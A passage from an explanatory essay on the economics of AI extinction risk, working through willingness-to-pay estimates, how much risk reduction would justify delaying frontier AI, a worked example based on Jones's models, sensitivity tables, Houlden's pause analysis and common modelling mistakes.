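| 1% | 10% | 22% | 29% |
| 10% | 67% | 81% | 80% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports even higher figures. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. The paper concludes that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that it spent only about $50 million in 2020.

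The 87.5 percent figure doesn't depend much on the paper's unusual way of valuing life, which matters far less at γ = 1 than at higher values. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the figure is still 80 percent. The figure is high because the payment comes out of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year. Someone who gives up seven eighths of their consumption is back at today's living standard after about seven years, and rich soon after that. In terms of welfare, the payment is equivalent to delaying the boom by about eight years. That delay is long but sounds much less extreme than living on an eighth of one's income forever. The payment is also money that nobody has yet, so the figure can't serve as a budget for safety research this year.

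### Whether small risks are a guide to extinction

All of these calculations except the one in *The Economics of p(doom)* take the value of life from choices about small risks, such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley put the typical change in risk in such choices at around 1 in 10,000, which is one hundredth the size of a 1 percent risk of extinction.

Pindyck and Martin warn that the value of a statistical life doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid certain death, or even a substantial risk of it. They expect that amount to be much higher. One reason is that money is of little use to people after they die, so those who face a high risk of death have less reason to keep it. This effect raises the value of safety by only about 11 percent when the risk of death is 10 percent, but doubles it when the risk is 50 percent.

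Limited budgets, however, lower what people would pay. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, nearly three times what the country would produce in 40 years at its present rate. No government could pay that, even to prevent certain extinction. Multiplying $10 million by the risk is therefore reasonable for a risk of 0.1 percent, questionable for 1 percent, and useless for 10 percent, where the result is $1 million a person. A utility function avoids this problem because the sacrifice can never exceed what people have. This is why the shares in the table rise less than tenfold between a 1 percent and a 10 percent risk.

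Another difficulty is that the value of life may rise more slowly with income than Jones's formula implies. Pindyck and Martin cite estimates that it rises only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, so doubling someone's income would raise the value of their life by a little under half. In Jones's formula, it more than doubles at γ = 1 and more than quadruples at γ = 2. If these estimates also hold at the incomes AI might bring, people will give up a smaller share of their consumption for the same reduction in risk as they get richer. That would help the growth argument, but it would also conflict with any γ above 1 in the standard formula, as the legal scholar Louis Kaplow showed in 2005.

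Pay for risky jobs also leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work expects their children, their town and everyone else to carry on if they die. Wage evidence is therefore better as a cautious starting point for valuing small reductions in risk than as an estimate of what humanity's survival is worth.

### The delay that a willingness to pay would justify

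Once a delay is over, it acts like a permanent tax on consumption. If frontier AI would add *x* percentage points to growth, a delay of *D* years lowers later consumption by 1 − e^(−*xD*/100). Solving for *D* gives the longest delay that a given willingness to pay would cover:

| Share of consumption people would give up for ever | Growth of 2% instead of 10% during the delay | 4% instead of 10% | 4% instead of 5% |
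|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1 year |
| 5% | 8 months | 10 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 16 months | 21 months | 10.5 years |

These delays are slightly too short because the loss builds up gradually during the delay instead of starting in full on the first day. The last column shows how much the growth forecast matters. People who expect frontier AI to add one point to growth should be willing to wait six times as long as people who expect it to add six.

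Small risk reductions would justify such payments. At γ = 1.5, if survivors will enjoy 10 percent growth, people should give up 1 percent of consumption to remove about 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk, 5 percent to remove 0.2 points and 10 percent to remove 0.4. On Lifland's estimate of the delay, Amodei's waiting period would lower consumption by about 2 percent, which would be justified if it removed at least a little under 0.1 points.

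Jones's percentages need a different conversion because the spending lasts ten years rather than forever. At γ = 1.5, spending 1 percent of income on safety for ten years reduces welfare about as much as postponing 10 percent growth by three weeks. Spending 5 percent reduces it as much as a four-month delay. So someone who accepts that society should spend 1 percent of GDP on AI safety has accepted a much smaller welfare loss than a one-year pause would cause.

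Safety spending and a slowdown also do different things. Spending pays for researchers, chips and security while AI development continues. A slowdown provides time, which some research needs however large its budget, since nobody can find out in a month how an AI system behaves over a year of use. But extra time helps little unless people use it for research, and a large safety budget may achieve little if each new model arrives before anyone understands the last one. A tax on AI chips could provide some time and some funding, and Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should levy one and spend the revenue on safety research.

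A government that both spends on safety and slows AI can't credit each policy with the full value of removing the risk. At γ = 1, removing a 1 percent risk is worth about 10 percent of consumption. If safety spending has already halved that risk, a slowdown can remove at most the remaining half a percentage point, which is worth about 5 percent of consumption and would justify a delay of eight months instead of sixteen.

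## Work a complete example

This example combines the steps so far. Suppose a frontier AI is ready today and has a one-time chance p₀ of killing everyone at launch. People can launch it now, or wait five years and launch it at a lower risk, p₁. How far must the risk fall to justify the wait? The answer below is an original illustration based on Jones's second model, and Jones did not publish it.

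The economy grows 2 percent a year before AI is launched and 10 percent a year after. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. At first, AI brings no cures and nothing else threatens extinction.

### The calculation

Let W be the welfare people get from launching now if they survive, A their welfare during the five-year wait, and B their welfare after a delayed launch if they survive that. Nothing dangerous happens during the wait, so people get A for certain. The two options tie when:

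(1 − p₀)W = A + (1 − p₁)B

With log utility (γ = 1), a year at today's standard of living is worth 6 units, and utility rises by 0.10 a year if people launch now. Discounting that endless stream at 2 percent gives:

W = 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 300 + 250 = 550

During the wait, utility also starts at 6 but rises by only 0.02 a year. One unit a year for five years has a discounted value of 4.758, and a stream that starts at zero and grows by one unit a year has a discounted value of 11.70. So:

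A = 6 × 4.758 + 0.02 × 11.70 = 28.8

By the time of the delayed launch, utility has reached 6.1. The future from then on is worth 6.1/0.02 + 250, or 555 units, and discounting it for five years multiplies it by e^(−0.1), or 0.905:

B = 0.905 × 555 = 502.2

If p₀ is 5 percent, launching now is worth 0.95 × 550 = 522.5 units. Subtracting A leaves 493.7, and dividing by B gives a required survival chance of 98.3 percent. The risk therefore has to fall from 5 percent to 1.7 percent, or by 3.3 percentage points. If p₀ is 10 percent, the risk has to fall by 2.8 points.

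At γ = 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's:

W = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

A = 7 × 4.758 − 4.532 = 28.8

B = 0.905 × (7/0.02 − 0.905/0.12) = 309.9

The 4.532 is the discounted value of 1/*c* over the five years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the required survival chance is (324.6 − 28.8)/309.9, or 95.5 percent, so the risk has to fall by about 0.5 percentage points. If it starts at 10 percent, it doesn't have to fall.

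That last result looks odd until the equation is rearranged:

required fall in risk = [(1 − p₀)L − p₀A]/B

If AI were perfectly safe, the delay would lose L = W − A − B. At γ = 2, L is only 3.0 units per person, about six months of life at today's standard. People have a 90 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch to enjoy those gains, so the expected loss from waiting is 2.7 units. But waiting also guarantees them five years, worth 28.8 units, that an immediate launch would have a 10 percent chance of taking away. That guarantee is worth a tenth of 28.8, or 2.9 units, which is more than the expected loss, so waiting is better even if it doesn't make AI safer. At γ = 1.5 the same is true once the starting risk is above about 16 percent, and with log utility once it is above 40 percent.

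Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Over five years, a 10 percent risk falls by 4.1 percentage points, which is enough to justify the wait at every γ from 1 to 2. A 5 percent risk falls by 2 points. That is enough at γ = 1.5, where the required reduction is 1.1 points, but not with log utility (γ = 1).

### Changing one input at a time

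The table shows how many percentage points the risk must fall to make waiting worthwhile. Each row after the first changes one assumption. The rows are ordered from the largest effect to the smallest at γ = 1.5 and a starting risk of 5 percent. A figure above the starting risk means that even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify waiting. A negative figure means that waiting is better even if the risk rises slightly.

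| Change | p₀ = 5%, γ = 1 | p₀ = 5%, γ = 1.5 | p₀ = 5%, γ = 2 | p₀ = 10%, γ = 1 | p₀ = 10%, γ = 1.5 | p₀ = 10%, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| AI halves the death rate after launch | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| The wait lasts one year | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AI raises growth to 4 percent, not 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
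| Other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly extinction risk until launch | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The discount rate is 1 percent | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Existing AI keeps growth at 4 percent during the wait | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

At a starting risk of 5 percent, moving γ from 1 to 2 changes the required fall more than any row in the table does. But the best evidence puts γ between 1.25 and 1.5, and within that range the required fall only varies from 1.7 points to 1.1. Halving the death rate adds more than 2 points at every γ, so whether AI would bring cures is the most important open question in the table. The effects of two changes roughly add up. At γ = 1.5 and a starting risk of 10 percent, halving the death rate and letting existing AI keep growth at 4 percent gives a required fall of 2.5 points.

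The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is roughly proportional to the delay's length, so a one-year delay needs about a fifth of the reduction that a five-year delay does. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. One company's delay may not hold back the frontier at all, but if this one held back all frontier AI by six weeks, it would have to cut a 10 percent risk by only about 0.01 percentage points at γ = 1.5. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the twelve-year delay would have to cut a 10 percent risk by 1.3 percentage points at γ = 1.5 and by 7.2 points with log utility.

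The row on other dangers assumes that a safe AI would end them. If they instead continued at 0.1 percent a year after launch, they would act like a slightly higher discount rate, and every figure in the first row would change by less than 0.1 points. These dangers are a reason to launch early only if AI might protect against them.

A lower discount rate again favours waiting, but this isn't a general rule. In Bostrom's models, a higher discount rate favours an early launch if AI makes life much better, but waiting if AI only makes life longer.

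### A published calculation with a different result

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's first model to a six-month pause and got results less favourable to pausing. The extension assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, which the pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause made the larger cut in risk. Its effect ranged from a gain of about 3.3 percent of the future's value to a loss of about 0.4 percent.

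A low γ favours the pause in Houlden's model but counts against it in the example above, probably because Houlden's society can switch the AI off. Under Jones's stopping rule, someone with γ = 2 would run such an AI for about five years, at a total risk of 5 percent, so cutting the yearly risk by a twentieth removes only a quarter of a percentage point. Someone with log utility (γ = 1) would run it for 80 years, at a total risk of 55 percent, so there is far more risk to remove. Neither set-up is wrong; the one-time risk in the example above suits an AI that nobody could switch off.

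Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, which is easy to get wrong even with the right model. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the resulting table. The code had settled on local optima and missed pauses that the corrected version found.

### Mistakes to look for

1. *Treating a delay as a permanent loss of growth.* At γ = 1.5, the break-even risk is 10 percent for a permanent ban but 1.4 percent for a five-year delay that removes the whole danger, so quoting the first figure against a temporary slowdown sets the bar seven times too high. The sign to look for is a comparison between 10 percent growth for ever and 2 percent growth for ever.

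2. *Assuming no growth without frontier AI.* At γ = 1.5 and a starting risk of 5 percent, the required fall is 1.5 points if the economy stands still during the wait, 1.1 if it grows at 2 percent and 0.7 if existing AI keeps it growing at 4. In one of Houlden's cases, adding baseline growth to Jones's first model cut the time people should run a dangerous AI from 37 years to 15.

3. *Discounting twice.* The 2 percent rate in the example already includes a 1 percent death rate. Someone who adds another point because people may not live to see the benefits would get a required fall of 1.4 points instead of 1.1. Bostrom warns against exactly this when a model already tracks mortality. Applying a market-style rate of 5 percent to utility, which counts rising wealth twice, gives 1.8 points.

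4. *Mixing annual or monthly risks with one-time risks.* The AI Futures Project gives a cap of 1 percent a month for each company as an example of a risk limit. Gan points out that a steady 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Over the 18 months that the Project expects the most dangerous period to last, it comes to 16.5 percent. Entering 1 percent as p₀ at γ = 1.5 would mean that no five-year wait could pay, since the risk would have to fall by 1.5 points. Entering 16.5 percent would mean that the wait pays even if the risk doesn't fall.

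5. *Pairing high growth with low risk.* Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful AI would bring 10 percent growth at a 10 percent risk, and a weaker one 4 percent growth at a 1 percent risk. At γ = 1.5, a five-year wait has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points in either case. Combining the powerful AI's growth with the weaker AI's risk raises that to 1.5 points, more than the entire danger, and makes waiting look hopeless.

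6. *Assuming that delay lowers risk.* The example finds the p₁ that would justify waiting, but it gives no reason to expect that p₁. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. Some of those choices could make a delay harmful. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen: development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If a five-year wait raised the risk from 10 to 12 percent, then at γ = 1.5 it would cost each person as much welfare as losing 17 months of life at today's standard. So anyone who puts a low p₁ into the formula should be able to name the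 work that will bring the risk down, and who will do it.
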